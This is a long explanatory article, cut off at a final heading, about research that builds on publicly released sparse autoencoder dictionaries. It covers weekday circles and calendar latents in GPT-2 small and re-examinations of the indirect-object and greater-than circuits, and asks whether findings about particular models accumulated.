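# Research built on publicly released sparse dictionaries: what was found, and whether it accumulated

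## What a released dictionary is, and what it would mean to build on one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training a full set of SAEs for a modern model is expensive, so since early 2024 several groups have published the weights (the learned numbers) of theirs for anyone to download. An SAE published this way is a released dictionary. Other researchers have used released dictionaries to study how two relatively small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and Google's Gemma 2 (2024), handle weekdays, spelling and the names of famous people, among other things.

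Everyone who downloads a dictionary gets the same numbers, so one group can in principle start from the exact component that another group described. Groups may have built on each other's findings about particular models this way, or each may have started over with the same dictionaries. Which of these happened depends partly on what sort of object a dictionary is.

### From activations to latents

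A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. All the models discussed here are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token, and 12 layers add to it.

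Researchers suspect that models represent far more features (properties of the text, such as "this is French") than they have numbers to represent them with. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the vector space and the directions overlap, which does little harm because few features are present at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of relativity, which matters in a question about Einstein but not in one about omelettes. The drawback is that any single neuron responds to many unrelated things.

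An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation **x** of *n* numbers into a much longer list of *M* values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each of the *M* units is a latent. Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, that is, when its value is above zero. Dictionaries differ mostly in σ, the function that produces the zeros. Early ones used a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and drops the rest. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use a JumpReLU, which drops every value below a threshold that training sets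 separately for each latent. Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second charges a fixed price λ for every active latent. The average number of active latents per token is the dictionary's L0. Older ReLU dictionaries penalise the sum of the latent values instead, which, as Gao and colleagues point out, also shrinks every active value toward zero.

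A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take activations with three numbers, a dictionary of four latents, a decoder bias of zero and a threshold of 0.5 throughout. For **x** = (3.1, 5.0, 1.7), suppose the encoder computes 5.0, 2.0, 0.3 and −1.2 before the threshold applies. The JumpReLU leaves 5.0 and 2.0 alone and sets the other two to zero. If the active latents have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), then

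$$(3.1,\ 5.0,\ 1.7) = 5.0\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2.0\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) + (0.1,\ -0.2,\ 0.1)$$

The last vector is the error, which is the part the dictionary misses. Its squared length is 0.06, so with λ = 0.01 and two active latents the loss is 0.08. A third active latent would lower the loss only if it cut the squared error by more than 0.01. Training favours a short and accurate sum, but the loss doesn't measure whether the terms mean anything. Researchers hope the terms will turn out to be things the model itself uses.

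The errors of real dictionaries are not negligible. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released the first widely used set for GPT-2 small. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports that these dictionaries account for between 91% and 99% of the variance in the activations, with L0 rising from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57 depending on the layer. Gao and colleagues used a more informative measure of such differences, the training compute needed to reach the same loss. With reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

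### Latents, features and addresses

A feature is a property that the model itself is supposed to represent. A latent is a unit of the dictionary, and it need not match any feature. Lieberum and colleagues adopted separate words because earlier papers had used "feature" for both, as many websites and papers still do. The distinction matters because one latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (splitting), and a general latent may not fire on inputs where a more specific one fires instead (absorption). Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open problem whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model. Anyone can check whether a latent fires on legal language by running texts through the dictionary, but a list of texts cannot establish the much larger claim that the model represents legal language as one thing.

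To find a latent again, a later researcher needs to know the model, the layer, the site within the layer, the dictionary's width (its number of latents) and sparsity, and the latent's index number. Most people look latents up on the website Neuronpedia, whose help page *SAE Features* gives the format for identifying one as model, then dictionary, then index. For example, gpt2-small@9-res-jb:21474 is a latent in Bloom's layer 9 dictionary. It appears to concern Star Wars. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) tried it on a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, and it fired on those names.

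A latent's address is easy to get wrong. The index is arbitrary, so latent 21474 at layer 8 is unrelated to latent 21474 at layer 9, and a retrained dictionary may contain no counterpart to either. Google DeepMind released several dictionaries with different L0 for most combinations of model, layer, site and width, so a Gemma Scope address is ambiguous without the L0. Layer numbers also follow different conventions. Bloom's layer 6 dictionary takes the residual stream before block 6, according to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB*, while OpenAI's layer 7 dictionary takes it after block 7, according to Neuronpedia's *7-RES_POST_32K-OAI*. Bloom's layer 6 therefore corresponds to OpenAI's layer 5, but the user must also centre the activations and scale them to unit length before using OpenAI's dictionaries.

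### Transcoders, steering and probes

A transcoder has the same two-part build as an SAE and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output *y*, again through a few active latents:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}, \qquad \text{error} = \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert_2^2$$

An SAE breaks up the model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of its computation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps in tracing a circuit, the chain of internal steps behind a behaviour. With attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents is linear, so an earlier latent's contribution to a later one can be calculated by multiplication. An attribution graph collects these contributions for a single prediction. McDougall and colleagues also trained skip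 transcoders, which add a term *W*<sub>skip</sub>*x* for the linear part of the MLP's computation, while the latents account for the rest.

Transcoders are imperfect stand-ins for MLP layers. On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did at equal L0, the reverse of an earlier result on GPT-2 small. They suggested several possible reasons, including the newer model's different MLP design and a mistake in one of the two implementations, but did not determine which was correct.

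Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. In the toy case, adding 4 times the first decoder direction to **x** gives (5.5, 8.2, 1.7), and the later layers continue as if that latent had fired at 9 instead of 5. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its second release, gives the example of a model that ordinarily says it has no personal preferences but, with a set of "pirate" latents switched on, says it is fond of plundering treasure. Researchers also ablate latents, removing a latent's contribution to see what stops working.

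A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. Gao and colleagues fitted one-latent probes of the form σ(*wz* + *b*), where *z* is a latent's value before TopK and σ is here the logistic function. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, they tried every latent and kept the best. If a latent does well on the sentiment task, for example, the dictionary has probably isolated something close to sentiment. But a probe can also take the whole activation vector as input, without a dictionary, so ordinary probes are an alternative to SAEs as well as a way to grade them. A good probe score alone doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

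### Dashboards and labels

Neuronpedia is an open-source site that Johnny Lin created in 2023. Each latent has a page, called a dashboard, that shows the texts on which the latent fired most strongly, the share of tokens on which it fires, and the output tokens that its decoder direction most promotes and most suppresses (the positive and negative logits). Visitors can test the latent on their own text, comment, vote on labels and collect latents into shareable lists. In October 2026 the site's search covered more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

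The dashboard has a label of a few words at the top, usually written by a language model. Labelling methods vary. In Neuronpedia's documented *np_max-act-logits* method, the labelling model receives the 24 tokens around the point of strongest activation, the token at that point and the top ten logits. One typical Neuronpedia dashboard shows a latent that fires on six tokens in 100,000, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled "phrases related to website features and user engagement". Nobody had commented on that latent or added it to a list.

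A label of this kind is a machine's guess from the strongest examples, which can mislead because a latent may behave quite differently at the moderate values that make up most of its activity. Bloom warned of this when he released his dictionaries and suggested looking for misleading dashboards as a starter project. Lin and Bloom called the automatic explanations "imperfect" and said they offered live tests because of this danger. Labels can also change without any change to the weights. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, for example, lists a refresh of the automatic labels for Gemma Scope. Readers may therefore struggle to identify the latents in a paper that picked them by label, unless the paper also printed their addresses.

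### The main releases

Five releases carry most of the work on publicly available dictionaries. The dates for GPT-2 small are those in Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*.

| Release | Date | Model | Sites | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's dictionaries | February 2024 | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, 12 layers | 24,576 |
| OpenAI's dictionaries | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | Five per layer, including attention output, MLP output and residual stream | 32,768 or 131,072 |
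| Gemma Scope | August 2024 (announced 31 July) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, selected layers of 27B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders for 2B | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, transcoders; 32 layers | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | As Gemma Scope, with transcoders for every model and some dictionaries that span layers | About 16,000 to 1 million |

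Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it heavily. He could train one of his dictionaries in about three hours, on 300 million tokens of web text. Google DeepMind's main Gemma Scope release is much larger, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total. Lieberum and colleagues say the project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, consists of 256 dictionaries. A doctoral student could replace Bloom's dictionaries over a weekend, but hardly anyone could train a new set for the whole of Gemma 2. When many papers use Gemma Scope, much of the reason is that training an alternative is hard, so their number is poor evidence that the researchers trust or even know one another's findings.

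Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Lieberum and colleagues tried these dictionaries on the instruction-tuned 9B model and found that they raised its loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained directly on that model. This gave later researchers some justification for applying a base model's latents to its fine-tuned versions. Gemma Scope 2 has separate fine-tuned dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models.

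### Four kinds of reuse

Later work can build on a dictionary study in four ways, which citation counts don't distinguish. A study might report, for example, that latent 4102 in one layer 12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B fires on the names of rivers, and that ablating it makes the model name the wrong country when asked where a river flows.

A second group might download the same dictionary and reuse its weights to look for latents that respond to drug names. Its paper will cite Gemma Scope and perhaps the river paper, but its findings would be the same even if the river result were wrong.

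Another group might copy the procedure (find the latents that fire on a category of names, ablate them, ask questions about the names) and apply it to mountains in Llama 3.1 8B. That would reuse the method and might show that it works in general, but it would not add to what is known about rivers in Gemma 2.

A third team might take latent 4102 itself from the released dictionary and steer with it to see whether the model starts to mention rivers in stories about deserts. Because this team has reused a particular latent, if the steering fails, that at least raises doubt about the original description.

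Researchers reuse the claim when they test the river finding or take it as a premise. One group might repeat the ablation with new prompts and correct the claim after discovering that the ablation impairs the model only on European rivers. Another might assume that the finding holds and ask which earlier latents activate latent 4102, so that its own result depends on the claim. Both need the original dictionary, since latent 4102 exists nowhere else, but other tests of the river claim don't. Reproducing the finding with a probe or a dictionary of another width is stronger evidence than a rerun on the same weights, because it removes the suspicion that the finding was an accident of one training run.

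### A test for cumulative knowledge

Lin and Bloom hoped that Neuronpedia would do for neural networks what shared databases have done for genomics, and they built its lists and comments to help researchers reach consensus. In genomics, annotations accumulate on a sequence that stays the same. A released dictionary's weights are also fixed, but they are only one of many possible decompositions of the model. Notes on a latent therefore describe the dictionary first, and they add to knowledge of the model only if someone shows that the model depends on what the latent picks out.

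Knowledge about a particular model therefore accumulates only if later studies retest, correct or rely on earlier claims about that model; sharing downloads is not enough. One way to check is to suppose the earlier claim is false and ask whether anything in the later paper would have to change. If nothing would, the later paper has only used equipment or borrowed a technique, however prominently it cites the earlier one. Refutations and confirmations both pass this check. A similar finding in a different model does not, although it may be worth more in the long run because it bears on what language models have in common.

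The rule about the same model is hard to meet in a field that changes models every year or two. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues listed as an open problem what algorithm Gemma 2 2B has learned for addition. In 2025 McDougall and colleagues listed the same question for Gemma 3 4B, and the result they proposed for comparison comes from Anthropic's work on one of its Claude models.

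## Days of the week in GPT-2 small

A latent has a single decoder direction, so on its own it can register only how strongly some property is present. That is enough for a property like "this is French", but the day of the week has seven values that repeat in a fixed order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models represent some properties in two or more dimensions that don't break down into simpler parts. They found groups of latents in Bloom's layer 7 dictionary for GPT-2 small that trace separate circles for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years.

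### Looking for circles

The search started from an argument about training. If the activations for some property lie on a circle, two latents are enough to reconstruct every point, but both have to fire each time, which raises the sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower when many latents are spaced around the circle and only a few fire at any one point. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained small SAEs on artificial circles. Neighbouring latents on such a circle have similar decoder directions, so a group of similar directions in a real dictionary may be parts of one larger feature.

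They therefore sorted the roughly 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each cluster *C*, they ran GPT-2 small's activations through the dictionary and kept only what that cluster's latents contributed:

$$r_C(x) = \sum_{i \in C} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the value of latent *i* and *d*<sub>i</sub> is its decoder direction. Engels and colleagues ignored tokens on which no latent in the cluster fired. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to plot the rebuilt vectors in two dimensions for inspection. The first component usually tracked intensity, and the circles appeared in the second and third, with the days in calendar order. They remarked that the whole shape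 was closer to a cone.

A flat picture can mislead, since any two unrelated properties will also fill a plane when plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent coordinates, as with latitude and longitude. They also called it reducible if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of them lower-dimensional, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. They scored each flat projection *f* on both counts:

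$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

*S* is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates *a* and *b* (how much knowing one helps predict the other) across all rotations. *M* is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. A circle should have a high *S*, because at any rotation the horizontal coordinate leaves only two options for the vertical one, and a low *M*, because no straight band holds many of its points. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 clusters by *S*(1 − *M*), with ε = 0.1, and weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the two scores kept weekdays and years near the top but put months 105th.

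These ranks support the circles, but Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three clusters by eye from about 500, without using the scores. They did not know why they had found so few others, and acknowledged that there may not be many.

### Why a circle suits weekdays

Adding days to a weekday is addition modulo 7, where the count returns to zero when it reaches seven. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, then four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 9, and subtracting 7 gives 2, which is Wednesday. If a model kept the days along a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, and the model would need an extra step to detect that a sum had gone past Sunday.

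On a circle, day *d* sits at the angle 2π*d*/7 and adding *n* days means turning by 2π*n*/7, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. Saturday is at about 257° and four days are worth about 206°. The total of 463° is the same position as 103°, which is Wednesday. A network can make the turn by multiplying coordinates, because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

with a matching formula for the sine. Engels and colleagues drew on earlier studies of small networks trained on nothing but modular addition, which develop circular codes and calculate with them.

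### The causal evidence comes from other models

Engels and colleagues wrote prompts to test whether language models calculate with their weekday circles. The prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", covered every starting day and every interval from one to seven days. They did the same for the months of the year.

| Model | Weekday problems right, of 49 | Month problems right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
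| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 small represents the days of the week in a circle, but it can't do arithmetic with them. Because it had no successful calculation to intervene on, the causal experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

In those models, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that maps the activation at the weekday token onto a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

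One of these experiments did use a dictionary, Engels and colleagues' own, trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means that the intervention succeeded. At layer 8, an ordinary probe gave −2.58, and a probe confined to the plane of the dictionary's weekday cluster gave −2.01. When they applied both probes at layer 6 without refitting, the ordinary one had no effect (0.03), while the confined one still gave −2.32. Clustering a dictionary can evidently find a plane that a model uses, at least in Mistral 7B.

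For GPT-2 small, the narrower claim is that one cluster in one dictionary reconstructs weekday activations in a circular arrangement that scores well on two statistical tests. The model may have this circle because of patterns in its training text, even if it can't calculate with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites two 2026 papers which found that regularities in training data can produce similar shapes. It also cites Feucht and colleagues (2026), who argue that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition, even though it represents those concepts in a circle. If they are right, the causal part of the original claim is also in some doubt for Llama, one of the two models it covers.

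### Calendar latents one layer later

Soon after the first version of the weekday paper, Leask, Bussmann and Nanda returned to GPT-2 small in *Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream*. They worked one layer later, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, apparently the eight that Bussmann and Leask describe in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Their study therefore had no latents in common with that of Engels and colleagues. They also applied PCA to the decoder directions, whereas Engels and colleagues had applied it to reconstructed activations.

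The weekday pattern persisted through these changes. In the smallest dictionary, a single latent fired on all seven days, and its direction was close to the mean of the others. The largest dictionary had ten weekday latents, seven for single days and three that fired on all seven. Single-day latents from dictionaries of different widths pointed in similar directions. A commenter on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* had suggested weekdays as a test of splitting, and expected one latent to become three, then seven, and ideally stay at seven. The largest dictionary was close to this prediction, apart from the three general latents.

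PCA worked less well for years. Applied to latents for individual years from 1900 to 2020, it separated out only a few from the twenty-first century. After Leask and colleagues added latents that cover ranges of years, the years fell into order around the plot. The angle in this plot also gave rough dates for latents not directly about years. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump, but "medieval" landed near "fascism". The researchers chose which latents to label from those that a person could date, so the plot is suggestive but doesn't measure the timeline's accuracy.

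Their attempt to find the groups automatically, using a different clustering method, recovered a cluster of years but none for weekdays or months. Finding the circle thus depends on the clustering method or the dictionary, although the layer 8 latents do show the weekday pattern when someone selects them by hand.

The follow-up reuses a claim about GPT-2 small. If the weekday pattern had been a quirk of Bloom's layer 7 dictionary, the follow-up's first result would have been different. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reuses the eight dictionaries' weights to examine whether latents are basic units.

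### The circle of years opens up

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), published a year later, stayed closest to the original material. It tested a mathematical theory of representation manifolds, which are curved shapes in activation space where each position stands for a value of some concept. The paper took GPT-2 small's layer 7 activations for twentieth-century years and isolated the year feature with a dictionary, following the procedure of Engels and colleagues.

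They scaled each vector to unit length, which removes the intensity direction, and plotted the result in three dimensions. The years formed a single bending curve. To test whether the years were in order along it, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each point's distance from 1900 along these links. This order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.97 (Kendall) and over 0.99 (Spearman), where 1 means identical order.

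An open curve makes more sense than a circle for the years, because 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Modell and colleagues argued that two-dimensional plots had hidden the distortion, and found similar bending in Mistral 7B's weekdays and months. Their criticism is slightly unfair to Engels and colleagues, who had plotted further components in an appendix, but it does improve the description of one group of activations in GPT-2 small. Neither team tested whether the model uses the order of the years.

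### Dictionaries that tile a curve

If a feature is continuous, a wider dictionary can always describe it a little better by adding latents for ever smaller stretches. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this with ReLU dictionaries trained on points from a perfect circle, where the loss can keep improving until dozens of latents represent the circle. A large dictionary might therefore use its latents on a few common curves and miss rarer features.

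Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such tiling on the weekday manifold with several dictionary designs, with different latents responding to different days. The design affected the shape of the region where each latent responded. TopK dictionaries divided the space by angle, whereas those with a penalty on the sum of latent values divided it along straight lines. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a remedy that uses a group of directions as the basic unit instead of a single latent, and its first illustration is the ring of months. These studies took the idea of multi-dimensional features, and often the calendar examples, from earlier work, but their conclusions don't depend on what GPT-2 small does with weekdays.

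### Between Monday and Tuesday

A circle of weekdays could be continuous, with meaningful positions between Monday and Tuesday, or it could be just seven points in a ring. Engels and colleagues noticed that their weekday activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. This complicates their own definition, because if the clusters are tight and the days equally common, a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the points, which raises the mixture score. They therefore looked for intermediate values in Mistral 7B, and found that "very early" on a given day shifted the activation toward the previous day and "very late" shifted it toward the next.

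Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but drew the opposite conclusion. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a separate early–late direction changed it by between one and two hours, so Llama evidently represents the time of day somewhere other than the weekday ring.

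They also found no other use for the gaps. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved toward the centre of the ring. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, weekday activations were widely scattered, but most of the scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. With that shift removed, the activations fell into seven clusters.

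They also measured how much a small nudge at layer 2 changes the model's state near the end. Nudges along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect at points between the days as at the days themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, and 6.7 times as much in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the ratio was only 1.3, and the difference disappeared for nudges in other directions. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state.

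They used no dictionaries and did not test GPT-2 small, so their result applies to the original finding only by analogy. The layer 8 dictionaries offer a little direct evidence that the weekdays are seven separate points rather than a continuous circle. A dictionary can use dozens of latents to represent a continuous circle, but the widest layer 8 dictionary, with nearly 100,000 latents, had only ten for weekdays, seven of them for single days. The dictionary's training could also explain this.

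The general idea has spread much more widely than the finding. *A geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists seven studies from 2023 to 2026 that found circular features in language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites Engels and colleagues in its discussion of dictionary design as an example of modelling structure beyond single directions.

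## Known circuits of GPT-2 small re-examined with released dictionaries

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a dictionary, so they had no independent account to compare it with. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers had worked out circuits for two other behaviours of GPT-2 small without dictionaries: identifying who receives something in a sentence, and predicting a year later than a given one. Later groups that studied these behaviours with dictionaries could therefore compare their results with an existing description.

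### Two circuits found without dictionaries

Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads. A head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current one. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this performance to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

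| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each token with the one before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
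| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers fail |

When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a search for the worst cases showed that the circuit was incomplete, since removing some sets of heads affected it and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09.

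They also left a specific question open. The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information about the repeated name: which name it is (the token signal) and where it first appeared (the position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching, which means replacing a component's output with the output it gives on another prompt. The results roughly fitted a sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

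Each *S* is 1 when the signal is intact and −1 when it points to the wrong name, and *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. But Wang and colleagues did not know how the model encodes position. They expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John", and called the question one of the most interesting directions for further work.

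The greater-than circuit comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They scored it by the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

where *YY* is the last two digits of the start year and *p*<sub>y</sub> is the probability of ending on *y*. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. In the circuit, heads including 9.1 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 use it to favour later years. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all the years after *YY*. Hanna and colleagues then gave the rest of the model a prompt with the start year 1701, so that only the circuit had the real year. The score was still 72.7%. When they did the reverse, it fell to −36.6%.

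### Before or after "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took up the question about position in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. Kissane trained a new dictionary for each of GPT-2 small's attention layers, and the team didn't use Bloom's dictionaries, although Bloom was a co-author. Each new dictionary was trained overnight on a single rented GPU, and the team released all 12.

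The group ran IOI prompts through the layer 5 dictionary, keeping its reconstruction error so that the model's behaviour didn't change. They then set one latent at a time to zero. Zeroing any of three latents noticeably lowered the logit difference. Judging from the latents' dashboards, all three appeared to fire on a repeated word that had earlier stood next to "and". The position signal might therefore record only whether "John" had come before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

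Kissane and colleagues tested this idea without the dictionary. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a prompt that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. In a second test, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

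The first result counts against Wang and colleagues' guess, because the extra text between the mentions changed the distance they had expected to matter. Their circuit still holds, with a better description of what one part of it transmits. Since 43% remained in the second test, "and" may not be the only cue, or the model may treat "alongside" somewhat like "and". The finding also applies only to sentences with a certain structure. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so in their prompts, whether a name came before or after "and" always matched its place in the order of names.

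Two other findings make it less likely that this result was an accident of one training run. Kissane and colleagues note that Ge and colleagues (2024) also found latents related to "and" in this task, and that Keith Wynroe independently made related observations.

The dictionaries were less informative about the rest of the circuit. Replacing attention outputs with their reconstructions left IOI performance roughly unchanged at layers 1 to 6, but lowered the logit difference at layers 0, 7 and 8. At layers 9 to 11, it raised the logit difference but distorted the model's predictions in other ways. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the second half of the circuit is in the layers where these dictionaries do worst on this task.

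### A survey of all 144 heads

These dictionaries rebuild the outputs of a layer's 12 heads laid end to end, so every decoder direction *d*<sub>i</sub> divides into 12 slices, one per head. Kissane and colleagues used the relative length of each slice to estimate how much head *k* contributes to latent *i*:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}$$

Robert Krzyzanowski then inspected the ten highest-scoring latents for each of the model's 144 heads. For 14 heads, all ten seemed related. Another eight had one or two exceptions, four had latents of exactly two kinds, and the other 118 had a wider mixture. The paper concludes that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

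That figure depends on what counts as one job. All ten latents of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and promote words that suit it. The survey counted the head as mixed because some of the topics were unrelated, but someone else might call it a single-purpose "context" head. The latents also vary in quality. The researchers checked 30 random latents per layer and found a clear pattern in an average of 80%, but in only 60% at layer 8.

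They did confirm one case without the dictionary. The top latents of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits seen earlier and completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. When they ablated the layer 10 heads one at a time on artificial prompts for the two tasks, ablating 10.2 hurt performance most on both. Wang and colleagues had listed 10.2 as a backup name mover, so the IOI circuit describes only part of what this head does.

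The survey's results matched the older circuit in several places. Some late-layer latents strongly promote a name from earlier in the text, and heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the three name movers, contribute most to them. Layer 3 latents for repeated tokens depend heavily on head 3.0. Latent 1610 in layer 10 suppresses a word that has already appeared, mainly through the negative name mover 10.7.

The dictionaries also helped with the older puzzle of why models have so many induction heads that seem redundant. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top latents of head 5.1 fired mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage, which suggested that it needs a longer match than 5.5 does. On random repeated text, 5.1's average attention to the expected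 token rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match grew longer, while 5.5's was already 0.7 for short matches. Kissane and colleagues then changed one word in real passages to shorten a long match. Head 5.1's attention dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed at 0.43. This evidence is stronger than the general survey because the dictionary only supplied the hypothesis, and both tests measured attention directly.

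### Greater-than with transcoders

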